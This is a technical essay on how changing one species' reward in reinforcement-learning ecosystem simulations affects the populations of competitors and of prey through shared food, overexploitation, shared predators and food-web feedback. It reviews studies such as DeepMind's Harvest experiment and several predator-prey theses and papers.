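Separate foods are the most familiar example. Suppose the meadow has shrubs as well as grass, each growing as the grass did before. Sheep have an attack rate of 0.02 on grass and 0.01 on shrubs, and goats have the reverse. The meadow supports about 22 of each. If shaping raises the sheep's attack rate on grass to 0.025, the goats fall only to about 20, although the same improvement wiped them out before. If it makes the sheep 25% better at eating both foods, the goats fall to about 13. The sheep would have to become twice as good at eating both to drive the goats out.

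A refuge protects the goats more simply. If the meadow lies next to an identical hillside that only goats can climb, 25 goats can live there whatever the sheep do below. For goats to survive there, the hillside only has to be able to hold more than 50 units of grass, the least they can live on.

Two species can also coexist on a single food if crowding within each species raises its death rate. Suppose each species has its own disease, which adds 0.002 to an animal's death rate for every living member of its species. Before any shaping, the meadow holds 10 sheep and 10 goats, with the grass at 60. Raising the sheep's attack rate to 0.025 changes this to about 16 sheep and 3 goats. The goats survive because their death rate from disease falls as they become rarer, while the sheep's rises as they become more common. In a simulation that tracks individual animals, though, three goats could easily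 die out by chance.

Two species can also coexist on the same food if its supply fluctuates. In the proof above, an animal's intake is proportional to the amount of food, but a real or simulated grazer can eat only so fast. In an example in *Week 12*, one species' intake levels off as food increases and the other's does not. The first breaks even at a food level of 100 and the second at 111, so by the R* rule the first should win. But the first species makes the food supply cycle, and the average food level is high enough for the second to grow when it is rare. Both survive, and their numbers keep fluctuating.

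Stevenson found that seasons could also allow coexistence, but only under narrow conditions. Slow breeders entered winter with larger reserves, while fast breeders recovered quickly from low numbers in spring. Even in the most favourable settings, the result varied with the random seed, the number that fixes a simulation's chance events. With one kind of winter, the ten runs lasted an average of 310,000 generations before losing a species, with a standard deviation of 334,000. One run still had both species after a million generations.

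In one case, a competitor for the same food helped a species survive. Fast breeders living alone ate so much in summer that they stored too little for the winter, and they died out in all 110 runs. Stevenson reports that slow breeders could keep them from dying out by taking up space in which the fast breeders would otherwise have multiplied.

### Can learners find separate niches?

In these examples the designer decides what each species can eat. Agents that learn might instead divide up the food themselves, since a goat that competes badly for grass has a reason to try shrubs.

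*Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (Li, 2026) tested a similar idea on forecasting tasks. Eight learners made predictions in six areas, including cryptocurrency prices, weather and taxi traffic. Conditions in each area switched among four to six types, such as clear, cloudy, rainy and extreme weather. In every round, each learner picked one of five forecasting methods, and only the learner with the best result updated what it had learned. The winner also shifted its "affinity", a set of weights over the types of conditions, toward the type in which it had just won.

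Li measured specialisation with an index that is 0 when a learner's weights are equal and 1 when all the weight is on one type. A learner with 70% of its weight on one of four types and 10% on each of the others scores 0.32. Learners with no reward for specialising scored 0.329 on average, compared with 0.127 for learners that picked methods at random. When learners could earn a bonus of up to 30% in their favourite conditions, the average rose to 0.747.

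Li concludes that competition alone is enough to produce specialists and that the bonus only speeds up the process. The bonus clearly matters, and its effect shows that a fairly small change in reward can make learners differ much more in what they do. The claim about competition is harder to accept because, as Li acknowledges, the study lacks a comparison with learners that improve without competing, which is needed to isolate the effect of competition. The index also measures how narrow each learner is, not whether the learners differ from one another, so eight learners that all specialised in rain would score 1.

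Li also offers a proof that two learners can't share a niche in equilibrium when there are more learners than niches, but the proof contains a miscount. When a learner moves to a new niche, the proof subtracts one from the number of competitors there instead of adding one. Suppose eight learners are spread evenly over four equally valuable niches, so each wins half the time. A learner that moved would share its new niche with two others and win only a third of the time. It does better to stay, so two learners can share a niche in equilibrium.

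The larger difference from an ecosystem is that Li's learners never die, so one that loses hundreds of rounds can still find a better niche in the next. A goat population that halves every 35 units of time has to discover the shrubs before it dies out. If the meadow has only grass, there is no second food for the goats to learn to eat.

### Fighting over food

Sheep could also harm the goats directly, by driving them off the grass or injuring them, which is called interference competition. The sheep could then displace the goats without being better at grazing. Suppose both species have the original attack rate of 0.02, but each sheep adds 0.001 to the death rate of every goat. The goats die out, and the meadow ends up with 25 sheep and 50 units of grass, compared with 40 units when the sheep won by grazing better. The final amount of grass can therefore help an experimenter tell which kind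 of competition removed the goats.

A designer who wants to protect the goats from hungrier sheep has to change how much grass the sheep take or give the goats another food. If the sheep were instead fighting the goats, the designer could change the reward to make fighting less attractive.

For the honors project *Shaping Emergent Competitive and Cooperative Behaviors in Multi-Agent General-Sum Games* at Seattle Pacific University, Erickson (2026) changed the rewards for teams of agents that could mine asteroids or fight each other. Increasing either the penalty for dying or the reward for mining reduced the fighting and left more agents alive at the end of an episode. Neither change stopped the fighting completely, which Erickson attributes to the agents' pursuit of short-term reward.

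Both changes could work because each can make mining worth more than fighting. Suppose an agent wins 60% of its fights and dies in the rest, earning 5 points for a win and losing 5 for a death. A fight is then worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1 point on average. If mining for the same length of time earns 0.5 points, the agent should fight. Doubling the penalty for death makes a fight worth −1 point, so the agent should mine. Raising the reward for mining to 1.5 points also makes mining the better choice, without changing the penalty for death.

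Erickson's project is one of the few experiments that change rewards and count the surviving agents, so it supports a link between rewards and survival. But it counts agents alive at the end of an episode, rather than tracking a population that breeds over many generations. The agents also trained by self-play, which usually means against current or earlier versions of themselves. If so, both sides learned from the new reward, and the result isn't evidence of what happens to one species when only the other's reward changes.

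### The missing experiment

No published simulation appears to have changed the reward for one of two species that eat the same food and then measured the effect on the other. This may be because much of the work that applies reinforcement learning to ecosystems concerns predators and prey, a focus described in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026).

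The closest experiment is in *Decoding species coexistence* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which simulates three species on a grid. Species A kills B, B kills C and C kills A. Each kill leaves an empty site into which any neighbour can breed. Each species learns how fast to move based on how many prey and predators are next to it. When all three earned 2 points for a kill and 0.5 for surviving a round, extinctions were rare.

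The researchers then left A's rewards alone and changed B's and C's. B earned 1 point for a kill and 40 for survival, while C earned 40 for a kill and 0.5 for survival. About 68% of 1,000 runs ended in extinction. B did best. A did worst, because its prey had become harder to catch and its predators harder to escape.

This is direct evidence that a species can suffer from a change in the rewards of others, but it doesn't test exploitation competition, because the species ate each other rather than a common food. The researchers also changed two species' rewards at once, so the effect of each change is unknown. *Learning strategies for optimised fitness in a model of cyclic dominance* (2025) comes closer in one respect, because only one species in a similar circle learned. Evading predators tended to raise that species' numbers and hunting prey did not, but the paper's conclusions concern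 only that species' numbers, not those of its competitors.

Jiang and colleagues also found that even when all three species had identical rewards, small differences in what they learned gave them different population sizes. Across 6,000 runs, each of the six possible rankings was about equally common. In any test with sheep and goats, a single trained flock of sheep could therefore outnumber a single trained herd of goats for reasons unrelated to the reward.

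A proper test would need many separately trained pairs of species, half with the original rewards and half with a new reward for the sheep alone. The pairs with the original rewards are needed as controls because one of two equal competitors will eventually die out by chance. The experimenter could first run each species alone and record the level at which the grass settles, which is an estimate of that species' R*. According to the theory, the goats should then disappear if the sheep with the new reward bring the grass below the level at which the goats settled alone, provided that neither species changes its behaviour when the other is present.

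## How better foragers can shrink their own population

The sheep in the previous section drove out the goats by learning to graze better, but the meadow then supported 24 sheep, compared with 25 animals before. If the sheep had improved further, it would have supported far fewer. Overexploitation is consumption so efficient that it lowers the number of consumers the resource can support. A reward that makes each animal a better forager can therefore shrink that animal's own species, even without competitors or predators.

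### The peak in the population curve

With the goats gone, the equation for the grass becomes

dR/dt = rR(1 − R/K) − aRN

The number of sheep, N, still holds steady when the grass is at their break-even level, R* = m/(ea). The grass holds steady at that level when r(1 − R*/K) = aN, so the meadow supports

N* = (r/a)(1 − m/(eaK))

sheep. With r = 1, K = 100 and e = m = 0.1, as before, the attack rate determines everything else:

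| Attack rate (a) | Grass left (R*) | Regrowth per unit of time | Sheep (N*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0125 | 80 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.025 | 40 | 24 | 24 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 9 |

The last two columns match because a sheep needs m/e = 1 unit of grass per unit of time for births to balance deaths. Grass regrows slowly when it is sparse, because little is left to spread, or dense, because little room remains. Regrowth is fastest at K/2, so the number of sheep peaks there.

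The population is largest when the attack rate a is 2m/(eK), twice the minimum it needs to survive. An experimenter can check for overexploitation without knowing these constants by comparing the grass in grazed and ungrazed meadows. If the grazed meadow has less than half as much grass, better grazing will reduce the number of sheep.

The table leaves out the transition between attack rates. If the attack rate jumped suddenly from 0.02 to 0.1, 25 sheep would start eating five times as much grass as the meadow regrows. In the equations, the grass drops below a hundredth of a unit before enough sheep have died for it to recover, and the flock eventually settles at 9. In a simulation with whole patches and whole animals, the grass would probably disappear and the sheep would go extinct. If the sheep learn more slowly, the flock has time to shrink along with the grass.

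The peak exists only if food regrows more slowly when little of it is left. In Mesa's sheep model, a patch takes 30 steps to regrow regardless of how much grass is left elsewhere. If a grown patch stands for w steps before a sheep finds it, the 400 patches supply 400/(30 + w) mouthfuls per step, enough for 1,600/(30 + w) sheep. Better grazers shorten w, so the meadow can support more of them, from 27 when w is 30 to a limit of 53 as w approaches 0. Raising the reward for grazing in this model would therefore not cause overexploitation.

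### Why learners go past the peak

A sheep that grazes 10% better than the rest of its flock eats 10% more grass, because all the sheep graze the same meadow. This holds whether the flock has 9 sheep or 25. If its lambs inherit the skill, its descendants increase by 1% per unit of time while the other sheep only replace themselves. The advantage does not fade after the flock has passed its peak.

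A sheep that could foresee the damage would still have little reason to eat less. In the flock of 16, with an attack rate of 0.05 and 20 units of grass, suppose one sheep leaves a unit of grass uneaten. In each unit of time, this extra grass grows by 60% but the flock eats 80% of it, so the extra grass shrinks by 20%. Before it is gone, each sheep gets to eat about 0.25 units more. The flock gains 4 units in total, but the sheep that ate less gave up 1 unit to get back 0.25, or only 0.17 after allowing for its risk of dying before the benefit arrives.

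A sheep that holds back recovers more in a smaller flock. Among nine sheep with an attack rate of 0.1, it would eventually recover the whole unit it gave up if it lived forever, or half of it at the normal death rate. Both figures assume that the number of sheep stays fixed, but the extra grass would also feed more lambs, which would lower that sheep's share. A sheep with a meadow to itself would get all of the benefit.

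Training one policy for the whole flock doesn't remove the problem. The usual algorithms credit each sheep's actions only with that sheep's own later rewards, so when one sheep eats, the loss to the other 15 isn't counted.

This is the tragedy of the commons, in which people who share a pasture or a fishery ruin it because each keeps the gain from taking more while everyone shares the loss. William Forster Lloyd described it in 1833, and Garrett Hardin made it famous in 1968. It is one kind of social dilemma, where each agent gains from an action that leaves everyone worse off if everyone takes it. Elinor Ostrom later documented many communities whose members avoided it by monitoring one another and punishing overuse, neither of which the sheep can do.

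Biologists use the term evolutionary suicide for the extreme case, in which natural selection favours a trait that wipes out the population. This doesn't happen in the meadow above, because N* shrinks as the attack rate rises but never reaches zero. It could happen if the grass stopped regrowing once less than 20 units were left. Sheep with an attack rate just below 0.05 could then settle at about 16 animals, while sheep with a rate just above it would keep multiplying until the grass fell below 20 units, and then all starve. In a mixed flock, the sheep with the higher attack rate would still breed faster than the others until the whole flock died out.

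### Apples that stop growing back

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar decline among learning agents in an experiment at DeepMind. Twelve agents collected apples in a world now often called Harvest. An apple's chance of regrowing at each step depended on how many apples remained within two squares of it. The chance was 10% with more than four, 5% with three or four, 1% with one or two, and zero with none. If agents stripped an area, no more apples grew there for the rest of the 1,000-step episode.

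Each agent learned separately, with a discount factor of 0.99, and was rewarded only for the apples it collected. For about the first 900 episodes, the agents wandered, learned to head for dense patches and left plenty of apples uneaten. They then became so good at foraging that they ate every apple by about step 500 of an episode. At the low point, around episode 1,500, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. An agent alone on a smaller map learned to harvest sustainably.

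The twelve agents eventually recovered by temporarily removing one another from the game, not by learning to eat less. Each could fire a beam that removed another agent for 25 steps. They ignored the beam at first because it earned no reward, but learned to use it against rivals once apples ran short. Some agents were then always out of the game, so fewer were eating at any one time and the apples lasted through the episode. In runs without the beam, the agents often ran out of apples.

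When the researchers gave the beam to only one agent, that agent took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested the apples there sustainably. The other eleven generally depleted the rest of the map.

Perolat and colleagues kept the reward the same throughout, so the decline came from more training. Their agents neither starve nor breed, so the collapse was in the harvest (the third column of the table above), not in the number of consumers. Later simulations added death, and some also added breeding.

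### Predators that hunted too well

In the model, predators can replace the sheep and their prey can replace the grass. Lopez Ruiz (2026) simulated such a pair in *Ecosystem Simulation for Environmental Policies using Reinforcement Learning*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University. Both species learned, starved and bred on a walled grid of 150 by 150 cells. Grass regrew after a fixed delay, as in Mesa's model, so only the predators could overexploit their food.

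Both species lost a little reward at every step and a lot when they died, and they earned a bonus for producing offspring. Prey earned reward in proportion to the energy they got from grass, and lost reward whenever a predator was near. Predators earned a fixed bonus for each kill, plus reward in proportion to the energy they gained from it, which was a quarter of the prey's energy. They also earned reward at each step with prey nearby. Similar shaping had taught an earlier predator to trail its prey without eating.

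The animals learned by Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated return for each action in each situation. Their tables covered only 540 situations, each defined by the animal's energy, the rough distance and direction of the nearest target, and a few yes-or-no signals. The discount factor was 0.95.

Training began with one predator and one prey animal on a smaller grid. Over 1,500 episodes, the predator's success rate rose from almost zero to between 15% and 20%. Lopez Ruiz then trained the two species in turn, in cycles of two 350-episode phases. One prey animal learned in the first phase and one predator in the second, while the other species' policy stayed frozen. The other members of the learner's species used a frozen copy of the policy it had at the start of the phase.

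Lopez Ruiz froze both policies and ran them for up to 2,000 steps to see how the populations changed. The results chapter reports 50 random seeds for each of three checkpoints (saved stages of training), though the methods chapter mentions only three seeds.

After the second cycle of training run 48, both species survived in 31 of the 50 simulations, and the predators died out in the other 19. After the third cycle, the predators pursued prey across the whole grid. Lopez Ruiz considers their hunting the most realistic in the thesis, but it was also the most destructive, and both species survived in only 4 simulations. Only predators survived in 8 and neither species in 25, which leaves 13 with only prey. In the simulation that the thesis shows in detail, the predators multiplied until there were too few prey to feed them, ate the last of the prey and then began to die off.

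A separate training run, number 50, seemed to solve the problem. After its third cycle, both species survived in 48 of the 50 simulations. Its average coexistence score, which measures from 0 to 1 how well and how evenly both species persist over time, was 0.78, compared with 0.38 and 0.37 for the other two checkpoints. But the prey had packed into the bottom right corner of the grid, and the predators streamed toward them. A corner protects prey because a predator can approach from fewer directions, so this way of coexisting would disappear without walls.

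Even the count of 48 simulations makes the results look better than they were. One of those simulations had a coexistence score of only 0.02, although it ended with 321 prey and 162 predators alive. Its predators made 584 kills over the whole run, compared with about 3,900 and 4,400 in two of the best runs.

The drop from 31 to 4 fits the idea that better foragers can destroy their own population, but it's limited evidence. The reward was the same at every checkpoint, so the thesis compares stages of learning and separate training runs and does not isolate the effect of changing the reward. The prey also went through another phase of training between the second and third cycles. The 50 seeds show how much the simulations vary by chance, but not how much training does. Another training run with the same reward might have produced a very different third cycle, as run 50 did.

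Lopez Ruiz also tried to predict the number of predators by putting the simulator's settings into the equations above. With r = 0.4, K = 337, a = 0.28, e = 0.1 and a death rate of 0.71, the formula for N* gives 1.3 predators. The same equations give 158 when fitted to one of the corner simulations. Lopez Ruiz attributes this gap to predators meeting prey more often in the crowded corner. That can't be the whole explanation, because with the other values unchanged, the formula never gives more than 4.8 predators. It reaches that peak at an attack rate of about 0.04, and higher rates lower the number. The values for prey growth, energy or deaths must also be wrong for that simulation.

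The thesis also fitted the equations to real populations of hares and lynx around Hudson Bay, and of moose and wolves on Isle Royale, an island in Lake Superior. In the fitted models, a 10% higher attack rate lowers the equilibrium number of lynx by 8.7% and of wolves by 7.1%, which would put both predators well past the attack rate at which their numbers peak. However, in both fits, K ended up at the highest value the search allowed. A larger K lowers the attack rate at which the peak occurs, so these fits would make almost any predator look overefficient.

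### Predators that learned to spare their prey

Selfish learners sometimes avoid destroying their food. In *Towards Ecosystem Management from Greedy Reinforcement Learning in a Predator-Prey Setting*, Ritz, Hohnstein and colleagues (2020) trained a single predator that could not starve and whose only reward was 10 points per catch. The prey fled by a fixed rule, and each could copy itself after 100 steps if no predator was near, up to a limit of ten animals.

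In the first stage of training, the predator learned to hunt prey that didn't breed and that gradually sped up from a standstill. In the second, it faced one to three prey animals that did breed. If it ate them all, the episode continued without prey, so the predator got no more rewards until the next episode.

After the second stage, the strongest predator caught more prey than any of the hand-written rules did, including one that never hunted the last animal. With breeding turned off and between one and ten prey to hunt, it still left at least one alive. When breeding was slowed instead, the predator waited longer before its first catch. It seemed to be responding to the number of prey rather than waiting for a set time.

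The discount factor makes this result more surprising. The best results came from predators with a discount factor of 0.99, although only those with 0.999 should wait for the prey to breed, if we ignore the time that a chase takes. A catch now is worth 10 points. Two catches 100 steps later, after the prey has bred, are worth 20 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 7.3 points with a discount factor of 0.99, 18.1 with 0.999 and about 1 with 0.97.

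One possible reason is that the researchers trained 20 predators with each combination of settings but averaged the catches of only the ten strongest. This selection favours predators that held back for any reason, including clumsiness, because a predator that starts with one prey animal can catch more than one only by letting it breed. The tests with different numbers of prey and breeding times suggest that the strongest predator had learned a real rule, but they don't show how often training produces one.

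Restraint should be harder with a second predator, because either can eat what the other spares. Ritz, Ratke and colleagues (2021), in *A Sustainable Ecosystem through Emergent Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained two or three predators that could also starve. Each catch again earned 10 points, which predators shared if they were close together at the time, and the discount factor was 0.99.

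In a demonstration with two predators and at most six prey, the predators could hardly hunt at first, and the prey stayed at their limit. Then the predators learned to hunt so well that no prey were left at the end of an episode. Finally they learned to keep about two prey alive. Early in training they had always moved at full speed, but by the end they alternated between waiting and chasing, as one would expect if they were letting the prey recover.

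The first two stages match what happened to the apple collectors. The third does not, because these predators could not remove each other in the standard version of the game. Ritz and colleagues suggest that a predator loses just as much when its partner eats the last prey as when it does so itself, so both learn to avoid this. That explains why both would benefit from the prey surviving, but not why either would leave a catch to the other. It probably helps that there are only two predators, because one that holds back can expect roughly half of the benefit, compared with a sixteenth in the flock of 16 sheep.

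The study's main measure of restraint, the herding ratio, is also loose. It counts any episode that ends with between one and ten prey alive, which could include episodes where the predators were just slow to catch the rest. The change in the predators' speed is better evidence that they were waiting on purpose.

### What separates restraint from collapse

| Experiment | Consumers | Discount factor | Can they starve? | Result |
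|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues, lone agent | 1 | 0.99 | No | Sustainable harvest |
| Perolat and colleagues, group | 12 | 0.99 | No | Depletion, then recovery by removing rivals |
| Ritz and colleagues, 2020 | 1 | 0.97 to 0.999 | No | Prey spared in the best settings |
| Ritz and colleagues, 2021 | 2 or 3 | 0.99 | In some settings | Depletion, then a small herd spared |
| Lopez Ruiz, run 48, third cycle | 10 at first, breeding | 0.95 | Yes | Both species lost in half of the simulations |

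The number of consumers has the clearest effect. With the same discount factor, a lone agent harvested apples sustainably while a group of twelve ran out, though the maps were different. Numbers are harder to control when agents breed. The 2021 predators never reproduced, so sparing prey could not lead to more predators. In the Leiden simulations, abundant prey allowed predators to multiply, and any prey that one predator spared was available to all the others.

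Even a lone forager benefits from leaving food in place only if the food grows faster than the discount factor shrinks its value. With a discount factor of 0.99, the food has to grow by at least 1% per step, and with 0.95 by more than 5%. Prey that double every 100 steps grow by only 0.7% per step, which is too slow in either case. In *Online Learning of Temporal Dependencies for Sustainable Foraging Problem* (2024), agents that tried to maximise only their immediate reward ate everything and died, even when they foraged alone. In the same paper, groups of ten learners with a memory of past steps also became greedy, but more slowly, and 16% of them survived all 1,000 steps because they had failed to learn the greedy strategy.

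Theory suggests that patience alone can be enough for a group to show restraint, though it doesn't guarantee it. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, calculated what four self-interested users of a shared energy reserve would do if the reserve refilled along the same curve as the grass. They would sustain it with a discount factor of 0.95 per round, and would drain it only if they gave later rounds less weight than that.

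The researchers then gave the task to groups of four language models, each told to protect its own electricity supply. When total demand was no higher than the reserve's fastest refill rate, the models kept the reserve healthy. When demand was 20% above that rate, the reserve fell below its most productive level within five to seven rounds on average, which reduced the models' own later supply. They behaved like much less patient users than those in the calculation. These models were not learning from rewards and their number was fixed, so the result is evidence about restraint but not direct evidence about population size.

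Hunger can prevent restraint or encourage it. In the 2021 study, predators that started with few prey and little time before starvation never learned to spare any prey, because they had to eat at once. With more time they learned to, but with a great deal of time they had less need to hunt. For the slowest predators, hunger could prevent any useful learning. In one setting with ten prey at the start, slow predators that began with 500 steps before starvation failed in 96% of episodes, either catching nothing or leaving nothing alive. With 1,500 steps, they failed in 6%. In the Leiden simulations, predators often starved only after the prey were gone, too late for their deaths to relieve the prey.

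Finally, a predator can spare the last prey only if it can tell that prey are scarce. Both groups of predators that learned restraint could see across their whole world, although the 2020 predator could track only three prey at a time. The Leiden predators had only a yes-or-no signal for whether prey were dense nearby, and Lopez Ruiz considers this lack of information the main reason for the overhunting. That is plausible but untested, because the Leiden simulations also differed in having a lower discount factor and predators that bred.

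However, giving predators more information can also make them worse hunters. The 2020 study varied how many past observations the predator received. With a discount factor of 0.99, predators that saw only the latest observation caught an average of 1.05 prey per episode, and those that saw the last 20 caught 2.39. Those that saw the last 40 caught almost none. The prey in those runs bred freely only because the predators had failed to learn to hunt.

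If food can't grow back once it is all eaten, agents also have to restrain themselves consistently. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes language models in GovSim, a test in which a group shares a renewable resource such as a fishery. In one type of failure, the models took almost exactly the sustainable half of the pool in ordinary rounds, but then used up the resource by dividing the whole pool among themselves in a single round.

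## Effects that pass through a third species

The sheep in the shared meadow harmed the goats only through the grass. Ecologists call this an indirect effect because it passes from one species to another through a third species or a resource. A direct effect has no intermediary, as when a wolf eats a sheep and immediately lowers the number of sheep. Ives, Carpenter and Dennis (1999) note in *Community Interaction Webs and Zooplankton Responses to Planktivory Manipulations* that a species' response to any disturbance combines direct and indirect effects. A new reward for one species can therefore change the numbers of a second species that the first never meets and doesn't compete with for food.

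### Two prey that share a predator

Suppose sheep eat only grass, goats eat only shrubs, and wolves eat both sheep and goats. Without wolves, each prey population grows at a rate of 1.0 per unit of time. The wolves' attack rate is 0.1 on both species, so with y wolves each prey population grows at 1.0 − 0.1y. The wolf population settles at 10, where prey births and deaths balance.

The designer now shapes the sheep's reward so that they learn to feed better, which raises their growth rate to 1.2. The extra sheep feed more wolves, until there are 12 wolves and the sheep stop increasing. The goats' growth rate is then 1.0 − 0.1 × 12 = −0.2, so their population halves about every 3.5 units of time, even though they have as many shrubs as before and each wolf hunts no better.

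Robert Holt described this effect in 1977 and called it apparent competition, because someone who counted only the sheep and goats would think they were competing for food. The prey species that can hold its numbers steady against the most predators wins. In this model, that number of predators is the prey's growth rate divided by the attack rate on it. Sheep that learned to evade wolves would therefore harm the goats too. If evasion lowered the attack rate on sheep to 0.08, the sheep could support 1.0/0.08 = 12.5 wolves, and the goats would decline at 0.25 per unit of time.

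The goats' decline starts only after the wolves have multiplied, so a short experiment could miss it. An experiment with a fixed number of wolves would never show it. The simulations by Palak, Karlsson and Lopez Ruiz could not show it either, because they had only one species of prey.

Goats can survive if something besides wolves limits each prey species. Suppose each sheep lowers the growth rate of sheep by 0.01, each goat does the same to goats, and the wolves need 40 prey animals in total to replace their dead. The shaping then changes the populations from 20 sheep, 20 goats and 8 wolves to 30 sheep, 10 goats and 9 wolves. The goats would disappear only if the sheep's growth rate reached 1.4.

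### The response to a lasting change

A press perturbation is a lasting change to a species' growth rate, unlike a single event such as a storm. The shaping of the sheep's reward was a press of 0.2 on the sheep. Ecologists can calculate its effect on every species at once, provided that each species' growth rate is a constant plus a fixed contribution from every animal present:

growth rate of species i = rᵢ + Aᵢ₁x₁ + Aᵢ₂x₂ + …

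Here xⱼ is the number of animals of species j, and Aᵢⱼ is the direct effect of one of them on the growth rate of species i. The table of all these effects is the matrix A. At an equilibrium where every species survives, all the growth rates are zero. If p lists the lasting changes to the growth rates, the equilibrium numbers shift by

Δx = −A⁻¹p

where A⁻¹ is the inverse of A, the matrix that undoes multiplication by A. For the sheep, goats and wolves with crowding, the two matrices are:

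| Species affected | Direct effect of one sheep | of one goat | of one wolf | Shift per unit of press on sheep | on goats | on wolves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep | −0.01 | 0 | −0.1 | +50 | −50 | −50 |
| Goats | 0 | −0.01 | −0.1 | −50 | +50 | −50 |
| Wolves | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0 | +5 | +5 | +5 |

A press of 0.2 on the sheep produces a fifth of the shifts in the "press on sheep" column, or 10 more sheep, 10 fewer goats and one more wolf, as found above. Sheep have no direct effect on goats, yet a press on the sheep lowers the number of goats by as much as it raises the number of sheep.

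The inverse includes these effects because it solves the conditions for all the species together. More sheep lead to more wolves, which reduce the numbers of both sheep and goats, and the loss of prey then limits the wolves. These changes balance at the new equilibrium, so each species' population there can depend on every path through the food web, including paths that lead back to the same species.

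Some shifts have effects on the prey that cancel out. If hunters lower the growth rates of sheep and goats by 0.1 each, the table predicts one fewer wolf and no change in the number of sheep or goats. Only the number of predators changes, as in the Lotka-Volterra equations. *Generalized Modeling* (2021), a survey of methods for analysing such systems, gives the same result for a single harvested prey species.

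The first model of shared predation, without crowding, has no such table because its matrix has no inverse. Both prey's per-head growth rates depend only on the number of wolves. Any press on the sheep, however small, eventually causes the goats to die out.

When growth rates don't follow straight lines, ecologists replace A with the slopes at the equilibrium, but the formula is then accurate only for small changes. Liang (2026), in *Mutual Linearity in Nonlinear Population Dynamics*, shows that one part of the result survives large changes. However a designer alters the sheep's own growth equation, the other species respond as they would to a simple press of some size, as long as their own equations keep the form above. Two measured equilibria are therefore enough to draw the line along which the numbers of all the species move, even if nobody knows A. If the populations cycle, the same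 holds for their averages over time. (Liang reports that an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, derived the results under his guidance and that he then checked them.)

The line bends when a species dies out. In the example, each increase of 0.2 in the sheep's growth rate adds 10 sheep and one wolf while goats remain. Once the goats are gone, the same increase adds two wolves and no sheep.

Many changes of reward are not presses. When a predator hunts better, it gains food and its prey species lose animals, so the change enters at least two equations, as Liang notes for feeding rates in general. If a new reward raises the wolves' attack rate on both prey from 0.1 to 0.125, and their births per prey animal rise in proportion, the wolves' growth rate rises by 0.1 at the old population sizes. But better hunting also reduces each prey species from 20 to 16, and the wolves fall from 8 to 6.7. Treating the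 reward as a press of 0.1 on the wolves would instead predict a rise to 8.5.

### Why the direction is often uncertain

In 1988, Peter Yodzis used the inverse to study models of real food webs, varying the interaction strengths over plausible ranges. He found that a press on one species could often either raise or lower another's population, depending on interaction strengths that ecologists rarely know well. Attayde and Hansson (2001), in *Press perturbation experiments and the indeterminacy of ecological interactions*, say this uncertainty about direction is why the outcomes of such experiments are hard to predict.

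The sign of the net effect becomes uncertain when two paths have opposite effects. Suppose the sheep's grazing uncovers young shrubs, so that each sheep adds b to the goats' growth rate. Suppose each wolf also lowers the wolves' growth rate by 0.1, and everything else stays as in the table. A press on the sheep now helps the goats through the shrubs and harms them through the wolves. For every four sheep that the press adds, the number of goats falls by one if b is 0.005 and rises by two if b is 0.02. The two paths cancel at 0.01, so an ecologist who knew only that b was between 0.005 and 0.02 could not say whether the goats would increase or decrease.

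A diagram of who eats whom isn't enough to predict an effect that passes through a third species, because it doesn't show how strong each interaction is. Berlow, Cohen and Kokkoris (2004) report that this view is common among ecologists who try to predict population changes, citing Holt (1977) among others. A simulator's designer knows the physics exactly, but the attack rates come from learned policies, so the designer still has to measure them in running populations.

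In *How to predict community responses to perturbations*, Aufderheide, Rudolf and colleagues (2013) found that the most important measurements in model food webs were the death rates and hunting rates of long-lived top predators with varied diets. They also cite earlier work in which predictions for more than 25 species were practically impossible without very detailed information.

### Effects down a food chain

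A trophic cascade is an effect that passes down a food chain and usually changes sign at each level. For example, more wolves mean fewer sheep, and fewer sheep mean more grass. In the meadow from the earlier sections, sheep with an attack rate of 0.02 kept the grass at 50 units, which supported 25 sheep. If wolves raise the sheep's death rate from 0.1 to 0.14, the sheep need 70 units of grass for births to match deaths, and the meadow then supports only 15 sheep. A reward that made wolves better hunters could therefore increase the grass, even though grass is not part of the reward.

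The same chain can keep a competitor from dying out. The sheep that drove out the goats had an attack rate of 0.025 and could live on 40 units of grass, while the goats needed 50. If wolves that eat only sheep are added, and they need a population of 10 sheep to replace their dead, the meadow settles at 10 sheep and about 12 goats. The goats hold the grass at 50 units, and the wolves eat the extra lambs that this much grass supports. If the wolves disappeared, the sheep would drive out the goats as before.

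A cascade in a real lake shows how hard the details are to predict. After the peacock bass, a predatory fish, arrived in Gatun Lake in Panama, the fish it ate declined sharply, their prey increased, and the other top predators declined. Aufderheide and colleagues modelled the lake as 12 groups of species, used the inverse to predict the bass's effects, and got the direction right for nine groups. The model wrongly predicted increases for the black tern and a group of small fish, and a decrease for a cichlid that became more common.

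They blame these errors on rough estimates of the interaction strengths, which came from general scaling rules rather than observations of the lake. Tossing a coin for each group would get at least nine of 12 right about 7% of the time, so the result is only modest support for the method. It suggests that broad patterns, such as a cascade, are easier to predict than the fate of a particular species with several competitors and predators.

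### Three species in a circle

In some systems no species is at the top. Under cyclic dominance, A eats B, B eats C and C eats A, as in the simulation by Jiang and colleagues. The simplest version is well mixed, which means that every animal is equally likely to meet any other, and a predator's offspring immediately takes the place of its victim. If A, B and C stand for the species' shares of the total and a, b and c for their hunting rates, then

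dA/dt = A(aB − cC)

dB/dt = B(bC − aA)

dC/dt = C(cA − bB)

The shares hold steady when all three brackets are zero, which requires

A : B : C = b : c : a

Each species' share is therefore proportional to the hunting rate of its prey, as the review *Evolutionary games on graphs* also notes. With equal hunting rates, each species has a third of the total. If A's hunting rate doubles, A and B each fall from 1/3 to 1/4, and A's predator C rises to 1/2. This happens because A eats more of B, which leaves fewer B to eat C, and the additional C eat A.

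A designer who rewarded A for kills would therefore mostly help C. To raise A's share, the designer should get B to hunt more, since doubling B's hunting rate would raise A's share to 1/2.

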